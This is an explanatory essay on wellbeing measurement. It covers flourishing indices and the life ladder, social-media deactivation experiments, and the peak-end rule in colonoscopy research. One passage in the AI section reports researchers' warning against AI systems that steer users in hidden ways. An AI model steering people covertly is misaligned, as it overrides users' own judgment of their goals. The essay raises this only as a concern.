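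Helliwell and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that Indonesia ranks above Sweden because of the index's weights and not because of how Indonesians and Swedes evaluate their own lives. In the published averages, Indonesia scores 8.10 on all twelve questions and 8.47 on the ten that exclude money, so its average on the two money questions must be roughly (12 × 8.10 − 10 × 8.47) / 2 = 6.25. The same calculation gives 7.40 for Sweden. Money has a sixth of the weight in the index, and it would need more than 55 per cent for Sweden to overtake Indonesia. Reweighting the other ten questions is unlikely to help Sweden much, because Indonesia had the highest average of all 22 countries on eight of them. One of the eight was life satisfaction, so Indonesians also rated their lives overall more highly than Swedes did.

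The two sides also disagree about income. Helliwell and colleagues report that VanderWeele and Johnson attribute the Nordic countries' success on the ladder mainly to high incomes. Helliwell's group replies that the leading countries also do well on life expectancy, freedom, generosity, low corruption and having someone to count on. In their 2025 data, believing that a stranger would return a lost wallet was far more strongly associated with higher life evaluations than income was. Nordic people are especially likely to believe it, and researchers who dropped wallets there got more of them back. These findings are a good reason to doubt that money explains everything, although trust and wealth tend to occur in the same countries, so their effects are hard to separate.

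Helliwell and colleagues also argue that a government needs one goal, and therefore one measure, to compare policies for improving wellbeing. If a clinic raises people's health scores by 0.4 and a befriending scheme raises their relationship scores by 0.3, the government can't tell from the separate scores which to fund. But the flourishing index is also a single number once someone has averaged the answers, so this argument counts only against reporting the domains separately. Ministers could also weigh the clinic against the scheme case by case and defend their choice in public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaves some of the weighing to users of its Better Life Index, who set their own weights for eleven dimensions that the OECD has chosen.

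### What the ladder makes people think of

A single question lets respondents weigh the parts of their lives themselves, but its wording can influence which parts they consider. Helliwell and other colleagues suggested in 2010 that a ladder with the best life on the top rung might encourage people to think more materialistically and compare themselves with others. Later interviews and text analysis supported this suggestion, as respondents thought mainly about money and status.

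In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026), Padgett, Felton and colleagues, including VanderWeele and Johnson, used the Global Flourishing Study to compare the ladder with a question about satisfaction "with life as a whole these days". They had complete answers from 197,036 of the study's 202,898 participants, and calculated how strongly each question correlated with the other eleven in the flourishing index. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in all 22 countries. The next table gives the averages across countries.

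| Domain | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Meaning | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Health | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Relationships | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Character | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Padgett and colleagues had predicted that the ladder would track money more closely than life satisfaction does, but in 14 of the 22 countries life satisfaction had the stronger link even with the money questions. Relative to relationships, though, money matters more for the ladder. The ladder's correlation with financial security (0.33) is nearly as high as its correlation with relationships (0.36), while for life satisfaction the gap between the two is four times as large. A government guided by the ladder would probably give somewhat more weight to money than one guided by life satisfaction, although both would say that citizens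 had set the priorities.

The study's design may exaggerate the advantage of life satisfaction. People tend to give similar answers to nearby questions, and interviewers asked the satisfaction question among the index's other items but the ladder question at the start of the survey. Interviewers also repeated the ladder image before the satisfaction question, which could have made answers to the two questions more alike than usual.

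A larger difficulty is that Padgett and colleagues judge the two questions by how well they track the rest of the flourishing index. That is a good test for someone who already thinks the index covers the right things. Someone who regards health and friendship as causes of wellbeing would also expect a good question to track them, but would have no reason to weight them all equally. Alexandrova and Haybron found the same difficulty in the validation of questionnaires.

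The results support VanderWeele and Johnson's claim that one question misses a lot, at least in some places. Life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.72 with the other answers in Hong Kong, but only 0.24 in Kenya. At 0.24, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another. Many Kenyans must be satisfied with lives they rate poorly in other respects, or the reverse. The correlations don't settle whether their satisfaction or their other answers should count.

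### The same question in different surveys

Padgett and colleagues expect that replacing the ladder with life satisfaction would considerably change the World Happiness Report's ranking and shift attention from Scandinavia to countries such as Indonesia. Whether they are right depends on which survey one trusts. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares how countries rank in the Gallup World Poll, the Global Flourishing Study and the World Values Survey. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists put countries in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

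| Questions compared | Surveys | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder and life satisfaction | Both from the Gallup World Poll | 0.92 |
| Ladder and life satisfaction | Both from the Global Flourishing Study | 0.59 |
| Ladder and ladder | Gallup World Poll and Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 |
| Life satisfaction and life satisfaction | World Values Survey and Global Flourishing Study | 0.56 |
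| Life satisfaction and life satisfaction | Gallup World Poll and Global Flourishing Study | 0.23 |

Ranking countries by life satisfaction instead of the ladder barely changes their order in Gallup's poll, but in the Global Flourishing Study it moves about a quarter of the countries by more than a quarter of the list. Egypt, for example, is near the top of that study for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Gallup's wider coverage doesn't explain the difference, since its two measures have a correlation of 0.94 across the study's 22 countries alone. Both sides can therefore find support in the survey they know best.

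The last row of the table is the most worrying, because researchers asked nearly the same question in both surveys and got almost unrelated rankings. The comparison covers only 17 countries, and the surveys were at least thirteen years apart, so some of the countries may really have changed places. Time is a weaker explanation for other discrepancies. People in African countries rated their life satisfaction an average of 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll, even when the dates were matched as closely as the data allowed. That is nearly twice the gap between Finland and the United States on the 2026 ladder.

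The study considers several simple explanations, including translation, question order and survey timing, but none fits all the comparisons. For example, if the first question influenced the answer to the second, agreement should be strongest in the Global Flourishing Study, where the two questions are close together. But agreement is weaker there than in Gallup's poll, where they are at opposite ends of the interview.

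The links between people's circumstances and their answers appear more stable than the rankings. This fits Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding about the reporting function, that the direction of an effect often stayed the same even when its size changed. It is safer to conclude from such surveys that unemployment is bad for people than that Indonesians are better off than Swedes. Likewise, a company that wanted to know whether its assistant helps people would do better to compare randomly chosen groups within each country than to compare Indonesian users with Swedish users.

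### Who has the satisfaction

Both rankings use averages, and so does the WELLBY. Averages don't show how wellbeing is distributed, since a point lost by a miserable person and a point gained by a contented one cancel out.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tried to find out what the public thinks about this. They recruited 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party support. Participants rated the life satisfaction of five fictional people, from one who loves her job and family to one who is lonely, ill and short of money. They also chose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, with the order of the two tasks randomized. Some gambles were about a medical decision for themselves, and others were about a society in which they did not know what position they would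 have.

Choices between a certain outcome and a gamble show how much people value each level of satisfaction. Suppose a life at 2 has a value of 0 and a life at 10 has a value of 1, and someone can choose either a certain life at 6 or a gamble between 10 and 2. If she values every point equally, she should take the gamble whenever the chance of 10 is above 50 per cent. If she accepts the gamble only when that chance is at least 70 per cent, a life at 6 has a value of 0.7 to her, and the rise from 2 to 6 matters more to her than the rise from 6 to 10.

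Most participants chose in this cautious way, and they were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Their politics made no difference. Cooper and colleagues conclude that average life satisfaction is a doubtful goal for policy. How much the choice of goal matters depends on how quickly the value of an extra point of satisfaction shrinks as scores rise. Suppose half of a society scores 9 and half scores 4, for an average of 6.5, and the value of a life is the square root of its score. Lives in the two halves are then worth 3 and 2, which average 2.5, the same as in a society where everyone scores 6.25. Someone with these values would prefer a society where everyone scores 6.4, although its average is lower.

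Cooper and colleagues inferred from choices between gambles, rather than from direct statements, that the participants rejected averages. People often find such choices confusing, though the team did test whether a tendency to exaggerate small probabilities could affect the results. The personal gambles were also medical and sometimes involved death, so they differed from the social ones in more than who bore the risk. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that a person who accepts life satisfaction as the measure of her own life also accepts adding up everyone's scores. A government could adopt the participants' values in place of the plain average, but it would then have to decide whether to use the majority's values or some blend, and what to say to the people who disagreed.

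### Flourishing as a standard for AI

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard and colleagues (2025) test language models with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions of flourishing. They based the dimensions on the Harvard measure behind VanderWeele and colleagues' index, and worked with the research company Barna and the technology company Gloo. Some questions have correct answers and come from sources such as professional licensing exams. Other language models judge the replies to the rest. Each judge plays an expert in one dimension and scores the reply against written criteria. A judge can also apply the criteria for other dimensions, so advice about money can gain or lose marks for character or meaning.

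This benchmark scores a model's answers without tracking what happens to people afterward. If Ruth asked one of the tested models about the job, the judge models would score its advice that day. Advice that discussed her savings, her friends and her sense of purpose could earn full marks even if she then spent a lonely year regretting it. The benchmark could still penalize advice that ignores somebody's health altogether, but its developers chose the dimensions, questions and criteria in advance, and the judge models apply those choices to the text.

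Hilliard and colleagues defend using model judges by citing research in which such judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This agreement makes the judges a cheap replacement for human raters, but they may well repeat the mistakes human raters share. Agreement with people is also a low standard for personal advice, given how little the experts in the AI Security Institute's trial agreed with one another.

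In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose estimating how much an AI system changes people's flourishing compared with what would have happened without it, and weighing this against the system's costs and risks. The data would include surveys, behavioural records and administrative records. The three researchers do not offer the result as a ready-made reward for training, and they want the public to have a say in specifying the scheme. Nobody has field-tested it or calibrated its weights.

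They would also add safeguards so that gains in one domain, or for some groups, could not hide serious losses in another domain or for other groups. Under such a rule, advice that led Ruth to lose her friendships might fail however much she earned and however satisfied she was. Nobody would have to decide how many pounds an evening with friends is worth, but someone would still have to decide how large a loss is serious.

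Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, are more worried about who makes such decisions. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. They want developers to build AI that supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm, but they warn against systems that steer people in hidden ways or treat wellbeing "as a single objective to maximize". They think users and communities should choose the goals. One person might want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another might want one that holds her to her long-term aims.

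Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, made the second kind of choice, but she may not have said what it should do if she sincerely changed her mind. Ruth's problem is different, because she can want both money and friends and still have to accept or refuse the job. An assistant that left the goals to her could estimate her future pay and how often she would see her friends. Ruth would then make the value judgment herself, but before the move, when she knows least about what the year will be like.

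## Paying people to leave Facebook

If an assistant leaves the decision about the job to Ruth, her choice shows which life she preferred when she made it. Economists often use such choices to measure welfare. If a person refuses to give something up for $50, economists infer that it is worth at least $50 to her, without asking how satisfied she is or deciding how to weigh friendship against money. They assume that people choose what is good for them. Researchers can test this assumption on social media by finding out how much users would accept to leave a platform, paying them to go, and later asking them how they feel.

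### A price and a mood

Facebook charges its users nothing, so researchers look for the smallest payment that would persuade a user to give it up. One common method uses real payments. The user states the lowest amount she would accept, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, she is paid the amount offered and has to deactivate her account. Otherwise she keeps the account and gets nothing.

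Under this method, people do best by naming the lowest payment they would actually accept. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $50 to Ruth. If she claims to need $80 and the offer is $65, she misses a deal that would have left her $15 better off. If she says $30 and the offer is $40, she has to leave for $10 less than the month is worth to her.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online, spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and reported higher wellbeing. Their Facebook use stayed much lower after the experiment. Leaving also lowered the value they put on the platform, which suggested to Allcott and colleagues that the usual measures may overstate how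 much users gain from it.

A larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election also found benefits, but they were small. According to Northeastern University, the researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the controls for only the first week, which helped to rule out effects of the deactivation process itself. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for the Facebook group and 0.041 for the Instagram group, relative to the controls. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues traced the Facebook effect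 to people over 35 and the Instagram effect to women under 25.

Participants in both experiments knew that they had left Facebook, because there is no placebo for leaving it. Someone who expects to feel calmer without Facebook may say that she does, even if she doesn't. The effects were so small that even a slight bias of this kind would matter.

At face value, the two kinds of evidence conflict. A user who demands $50 to leave Facebook for a month appears to lose something worth $50, yet in surveys, people who leave report feeling slightly better. If the survey is the right measure, the researchers are paying her to do something that makes her slightly better off, rather than compensating her for a loss.

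### Habit, bad forecasts and things a survey misses

Habit could explain both results. Suppose Ruth opens Facebook whenever she waits for a bus. She might demand $50 to give it up for a month because she dreads the first week without it, even though she would miss it little after that. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial similarly kept wanting to talk to their AI as they enjoyed it less. Ruth's discomfort would be real, but she would go through it only once. If $40 of her $50 covers the first week and only $10 reflects what she gets from a month of Facebook, then $40 + 12 × $10 = $160 would compensate her for a year without it. An economist who multiplies $50 by twelve would value that year at $600.

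Users might also misjudge what leaving will be like. They may expect a month of missed invitations, then find that their friends text them instead. In that case, the payment they demand before leaving reflects a mistaken fear, and the payment they demand after a month away is a better guide to what Facebook is worth to them. Both explanations fit the lasting fall in use and the lower value people put on Facebook afterwards.

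But a lower value doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake. Someone who stops speaking French may lose her interest in French novels, but that doesn't mean she was wrong to enjoy them. A month off Facebook might change what people want as well as what they know, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues raised with Alice and her diet. We have good reason to trust the later valuation if leaving corrected a false belief, but if it changed people's tastes, someone has to decide which tastes count.

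Another explanation favours the original price. Ruth may keep her account for reasons that a survey about her mood would not pick up, such as following the news or letting old friends see how she is doing. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean*, studied how much of what people care about enters their answers to wellbeing questions. Their model of a person's preferences adds up how well things go for each person she cares about in each period of time:

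total = sum over periods *t* and people *k* of δ_t × λ_k × u_k,t

Here u_k,t is how well period *t* goes for person *k*, and δ_t and λ_k are the weights the chooser gives to that period and that person. She may use different weights when she answers a survey than when she chooses. In the invented example below, Ruth decides whether to spend another month on Facebook, and each weight combines δ and λ.

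| Effect of staying for a month | Size | Weight in her choice | Weight in her survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own mood this month | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Her friendships next year | +2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Her friends' pleasure in her news | +2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | +0.4 | −1.6 |

Ruth stays on Facebook because the total is positive by the weights she uses to choose. She reports in the survey that the month went badly, and neither her choice nor her answer is a mistake.

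To see what weights people use, Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,000 American adults a wellbeing question and then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. They repeated this with about 1,500 more. None of the wellbeing questions captured people's whole lives or futures. Answers to the common questions about happiness and life satisfaction, and to the ladder question, came closer to describing the present, with some weight on the past and less on the future. People gave most weight to themselves, then to their immediate families, and little or none to anyone else. A survey could therefore easily miss what Facebook does for Ruth's friends.

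People may not know how they arrived at an answer, but there is some evidence that they do, since the weights they reported resembled the priorities that earlier studies had found without relying on introspection. The harder problem for this explanation is that leaving Facebook lowered the value people put on it. Old friends and news are still there after a month, so if they accounted for the whole original price, it is unclear why it fell. Some of the original price probably reflected habit, error or a taste that faded.

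### When everyone else stays

People may also stay on a platform because leaving it alone is worse than using it, even if they wish that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked about TikTok and Instagram, using real payments, in three steps:

1. They asked what each student would need to deactivate her own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on.
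2. They asked what she would need if the other participating students at her university had also been offered money to leave.
3. They asked whether she would want all the participating students, including herself, to deactivate together, and what she would pay or need to be paid for that.

To make the last two steps credible, the researchers told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. The averages below are for students who used the platform.

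| Question | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues describe the first row as comparable with earlier estimates for Facebook. Both platforms are good for their users by that standard measure, but the average user would be better off without them by the measure in the third row.

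The first and third rows can both be accurate because they compare the present with different alternatives. Let *u*(on) be a student's welfare when she uses TikTok along with everyone else, and *u*(off) her welfare when she alone stays away. Bursztyn and colleagues set her welfare at zero if nobody uses TikTok. Then

value of access = u(on) − u(off)

value of TikTok's existence = u(on) − 0

For the average user, the first quantity is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(off) must be −$79. If we also assume that a mass deactivation is equivalent to TikTok disappearing for four weeks, the averages give a complete set of payoffs.

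| | The others stay on TikTok | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | +$39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

A student does better by staying on Facebook, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −$24 when they could have had zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without addiction or poor self-control, and the students could be entirely right about their own interests.

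Under the same equations, a company could raise what people will pay without helping anyone. If it makes being off the platform $10 worse and changes nothing for users, the value of access rises from $55 to $65. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example that iPhones display messages from Android phones in green bubbles and those from other iPhones in blue. The colour makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone, so it may sell more iPhones without making them more useful. An outcome standard that rewarded a product for the price people put on keeping it would also reward such a change.

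In the table, a student seems to do far better on a nearly empty TikTok (+$39) than on a full one (−$24), which is odd because a social network should improve as more people join. Bursztyn and colleagues note that this fits other evidence that people enjoy having what others lack. Students may also have answered the collective question partly out of dislike for technology companies or for their friends' phone use. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students valued the existence of these apps less than their own access to them, but still valued it highly. This makes a general hostility to apps an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against annoyance at friends' phone use, because map apps rarely cause that annoyance.

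Only 57 per cent of the students who started the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually keen to leave the platforms. On the other hand, participants thought the mass Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 per cent chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. This suggests that doubt about the plan made the trap look smaller than it is.

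*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiment, also reports whether students said they would rather live in a world without each platform. Fifty-seven per cent of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33 per cent of TikTok users. Five per cent of respondents said the same about map apps. Since 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for four weeks without it on campus, some of them apparently wanted a temporary break from TikTok but didn't want it abolished.

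Among users who wanted everyone to leave the platform, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) concludes from research at the UNSW Business School that platforms don't need to addict people to keep them. The payoffs above support that possibility, but they don't show that addiction is unimportant, and some of the students named it as their reason.

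The trap can explain why a platform's spread harms people who still choose to use it, but it can't by itself explain why people in the Facebook experiments felt slightly better after leaving alone. If being off a platform while everybody else is on it costs a user $79, people who deactivate while their friends stay should feel much worse. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the fear may be partly mistaken, since people may expect an exclusion that would not happen. A student could then be trapped by a false forecast, and paying her to leave for a month might free her without closing the platform. Or she might really have missed things that a survey of her mood did not record.

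Even if every student answered accurately, someone would have to decide how to combine the answers. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to have it switched off for everyone, so a majority vote among users would keep it. But those users would pay enough that the average across all users was a payment of $6 to remove it, so adding up dollars would switch it off. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students who didn't use the platforms, and 56 per cent of them would pay to remove Instagram, so including them might change the result of the vote. The payments don't determine whether to count votes or dollars, or whether nonusers should have a say.

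### Less polarised and less informed

Users' own welfare is also only part of what matters about social media. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced both political polarisation (the distance between opposing political camps in their views and feelings) and people's knowledge of the news. People who accept all these measurements can still disagree about whether the experiment was a success. Someone who thinks mutual hostility is the greatest danger to a democracy will count it as one, while someone who thinks voters' first duty is to know what the government is doing may count it as a failure.

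Combining the two in a single score would require weights, as with Ruth's income and friendships. Researchers could standardise both scales so that each unit is one standard deviation, but that only makes the units equal relative to how much people differ. If nearly everyone in a country were equally hostile, a trivial change in hostility would count as a large one.

Less polarisation may not always be good, either. People may become less hostile because they understand their opponents better, or because they have stopped following politics and no longer know what their opponents are doing. Both would lower scores on a hostility scale, and the fall in news knowledge makes the second explanation a real possibility.

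The payment people demand to leave Facebook can't settle the matter, because most of the effect falls on others. If Ruth votes on worse information, the harm falls on everyone governed by the winner. She has little reason to include the harm to them in the $50 she demands, and a survey of her happiness would leave it out as well.

The 2020 experiment makes the consequences of leaving Facebook less certain, even before anyone weighs them. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving the platforms had little or no effect on people's political views, their negative opinions of the other party or their beliefs about claims of election fraud. A presidential race may reach people through so many other channels that Facebook makes less difference than in a midterm. Whatever the reason, policymakers can't count on the reduction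 in polarisation found in 2018.

Leaving also lowered political participation in 2020, mainly online. For Facebook, Allcott and Gentzkow report no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, but people knew less general news and possibly believed less online misinformation. These two changes can offset each other in a combined index. Someone who misses two true stories and avoids two false ones may get the same score as before, although a person who believes a dangerous medicine is safe is arguably worse informed than one who missed two headlines.

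### Choosing against happiness

Choice still has advantages as a measure of welfare. Ruth knows more about her own life than any economist, and when she turns down $50 she takes account of everything she cares about, including her friends and the year ahead. She also bears the consequences, so she has a reason to think carefully that she lacks when answering a question on a five-point scale. Nobody has to know her reporting function, because she isn't reporting a level of wellbeing. The method also has a moral justification, since a government that overrules people's choices in the name of their happiness needs a good reason to think it knows better.

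People would want to correct many of the errors in their choices. Someone who overestimates how lonely she would be without Facebook, for example, chooses badly by her own standards. This is an objection to using her uninformed choices, but a defender of using choices to learn what people prefer can answer it by using the choices she would make if she knew the facts. Benjamin and colleagues adopt a version of this view, in which well-informed and carefully considered choices reveal what people prefer.

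Better information doesn't remove every conflict between choice and happiness, though. In earlier work that Benjamin and colleagues cite, several of the same researchers found systematic differences between the options people chose and the options they expected to give them the most wellbeing, in both real and hypothetical choices. Mistaken forecasts can't explain these differences, because the researchers compared people's choices with their own forecasts. A woman who takes the better-paid job while predicting that she will be less happy in it is knowingly choosing something other than her own happiness.

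What we can conclude from her choice depends on why she made it. She might be sending money to her parents, in which case measuring her happiness would leave out her reason for the decision. She might have given in to pressure from colleagues, or wanted the salary mainly to impress people she doesn't like. The data would show the same choice in each case. A hedonist would say she made herself worse off in all of them, while a desire theorist would want to know more about what she wanted and why.

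Benjamin and colleagues compared the weight people said they gave each part of life when answering wellbeing questions with the weight implied by their stated choices between different lives. The two were correlated but not identical, so surveys and choices will often show that the same things matter, such as health or family, but give different estimates of how much of one is worth giving up for another.

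If we use informed choices, someone also has to decide which preferences to count. Benjamin and colleagues mention a long-standing view in welfare economics that some preferences about other people, such as racist ones, should not count. If a man would pay $100 to keep a family of another race out of his street, he may hold that preference calmly and with full information. Most people would leave his $100 out of the total. They would probably include Ruth's $50 if she was staying on Facebook for her friends, but they might hesitate if she was staying because she was afraid of them.

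## A colonoscopy trial that set memory against experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues found that people who have been through two versions of an unpleasant experience often choose to repeat the one with more pain. This casts doubt on such choices as evidence of revealed satisfaction. They should be good evidence because someone deciding whether to repeat an experience already knows what it was like, while a student who names a price for leaving Instagram has to imagine a month without it. They should also be better evidence than shoppers' decisions to keep or return a television they never received.

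### Sixty seconds or ninety

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. The order of the trials varied between students. The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating was about 8.4 at the end of the first minute in both trials and fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which most of them still found distinctly unpleasant.

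The experimenters then told each student that a third trial was coming and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial had all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute of pain, so anyone trying to minimise pain would choose the short trial. But 22 of the 32 students chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment without the dial. The milder ending seems to explain this. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11.

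Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) report in *Back to Bentham?* that interviews gave no support to the idea that the students chose the long trial to prove they could take it, or because they enjoyed feeling the water warm up. All of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could. The paper adds that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short episode almost always choose the short one. The students also said, on average, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right. Seventeen of the 32 knew that it had lasted longer, and one of them muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

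### The worst moment and the last

Kahneman and his colleagues explain these choices by the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. One consequence is *duration neglect*, meaning that the episode's length makes little difference to the judgment. In an earlier study they describe, participants read series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The third series in the table below is invented.

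| Ratings | Total | Worst | Last | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The second series has the higher total but the lower peak-end average. The third adds five minutes of sitting without discomfort to the first, so its total is the same but its peak-end average is half as high. Someone who followed the rule exactly would therefore give a different verdict depending on when she thought the episode had ended.

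Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defend judging an experience by its total pain, using the example of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the two extra ones, then suffering adds up over time. They also tested duration neglect with pleasant and horrible short films, each in versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes. After they controlled for the best or worst moment and the final moment, a film's length had almost no relationship with how people rated it afterwards.

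The same bias also affects observers. Redelmeier and Kahneman first studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel, without changing the procedure. The examinations lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with patients' later ratings and 0.05 with doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic. Adding a hindsight rating from the doctor would not have corrected the patient's error, because doctors made the same one.

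### A milder last few minutes

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a milder ending would improve patients' memories and make them more likely to return. They recruited 682 outpatients in Toronto in 1994 and 1995 and randomly assigned 337 of them to a prolonged procedure. At the end of this procedure, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened the envelope containing the assignment only after the instrument had reached its furthest point, so the assignment could not influence how they treated the patient before then. The patients had agreed to join a study but never learned which procedure they had.

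Every minute, patients showed their pain by moving a marker on a screen, and a computer converted its position to a score from 0 to 10. After the sedation wore off, they rated the total discomfort by marking a ten-centimetre line. The researchers used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over a median follow-up of 5.3 years.

| Measure | Usual procedure | Prolonged procedure |
|---|---|---|
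| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Later rating of total discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The evidence that the milder ending improved patients' memories is good. A difference this large in later ratings would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. The evidence about returning is much weaker, since chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points in a trial of this size (P > 0.20). The gap became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and whether the doctor had found anything abnormal. The odds of returning were then 41 per cent higher in the prolonged group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent (P = 0.038).

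Adjusting made sense because the prolonged group happened to include more people who had never had a colonoscopy and more people with normal results, and both kinds of patient were less likely to return. But the researchers chose the three factors because those factors predicted returning in the same data, and the bottom of the interval is close to no effect. The prolonged procedure may have led some patients to return, but the trial doesn't firmly establish that it did.

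Unlike the cold-water experiment, the trial does not show patients preferring more pain. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the prolonged one, a fair approximation of total pain because pain and duration were almost uncorrelated. The prolonged group happened to report slightly less pain in the earlier stages, which more than offset the added time. Leaving the instrument in place added about one or two units of pain to a total of nearly 100, while the later ratings improved by 10 per cent.

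Patients still seem to have remembered fairly well how much the examination hurt, but to have taken little account of how long it lasted. Their later ratings correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) alone, and only weakly with duration (0.10). Nearly nine in ten had received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but adjusting for anaesthetic use did not change the difference between the groups.

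### What a return visit shows

In the trial, patients' later ratings of the colonoscopy significantly predicted who returned, but none of the minute-by-minute measures of pain did. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. A clinic might take a patient's return as a sign that she was satisfied, but any satisfaction it shows is with the examination as she remembers it.

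Much of the variation in return rates had little to do with satisfaction. Among patients whose examination was a follow-up, 73 per cent came back, compared with about 35 per cent of those examined because of pain. Some patients didn't need another colonoscopy, and the researchers did not know what each patient's doctor had advised. A hospital that ranked its doctors by how many patients returned would largely be measuring how ill those patients were.

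But returning can be good for a patient whatever it reveals about her satisfaction. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, a 50-year-old has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying of bowel cancer, and colonoscopy can reduce deaths only if people are willing to have it. Suppose that a repeat examination lowers a patient's chance of dying of the disease by one percentage point, and that the milder ending brings back five more patients in every hundred. Giving 1,000 patients an extra minute would then add about 17 hours of mild discomfort in total, bring back 50 more people and prevent half a death on average. Most people would readily choose that. The 50 patients would have done something good for their health partly because they misjudged how bad the first examination was, and a clinic that wanted accurate memories for their own sake would lose this benefit.

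Someone could also argue that remembering the examination is part of the patient's life. The examination lasts half an hour, but she may think about it for years. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of a Kenyan safari followed by slide shows and storytelling, which they treat as one extended outcome. An extra minute of pain at level 2 adds two units of discomfort. If the better memory then spares the patient ten minutes of dread at level 1 before her next appointment, her total discomfort is eight units lower. The researchers didn't record dread or later recollections, so even someone who cares only about how people feel from moment to moment can't tell from this trial which procedure was better.

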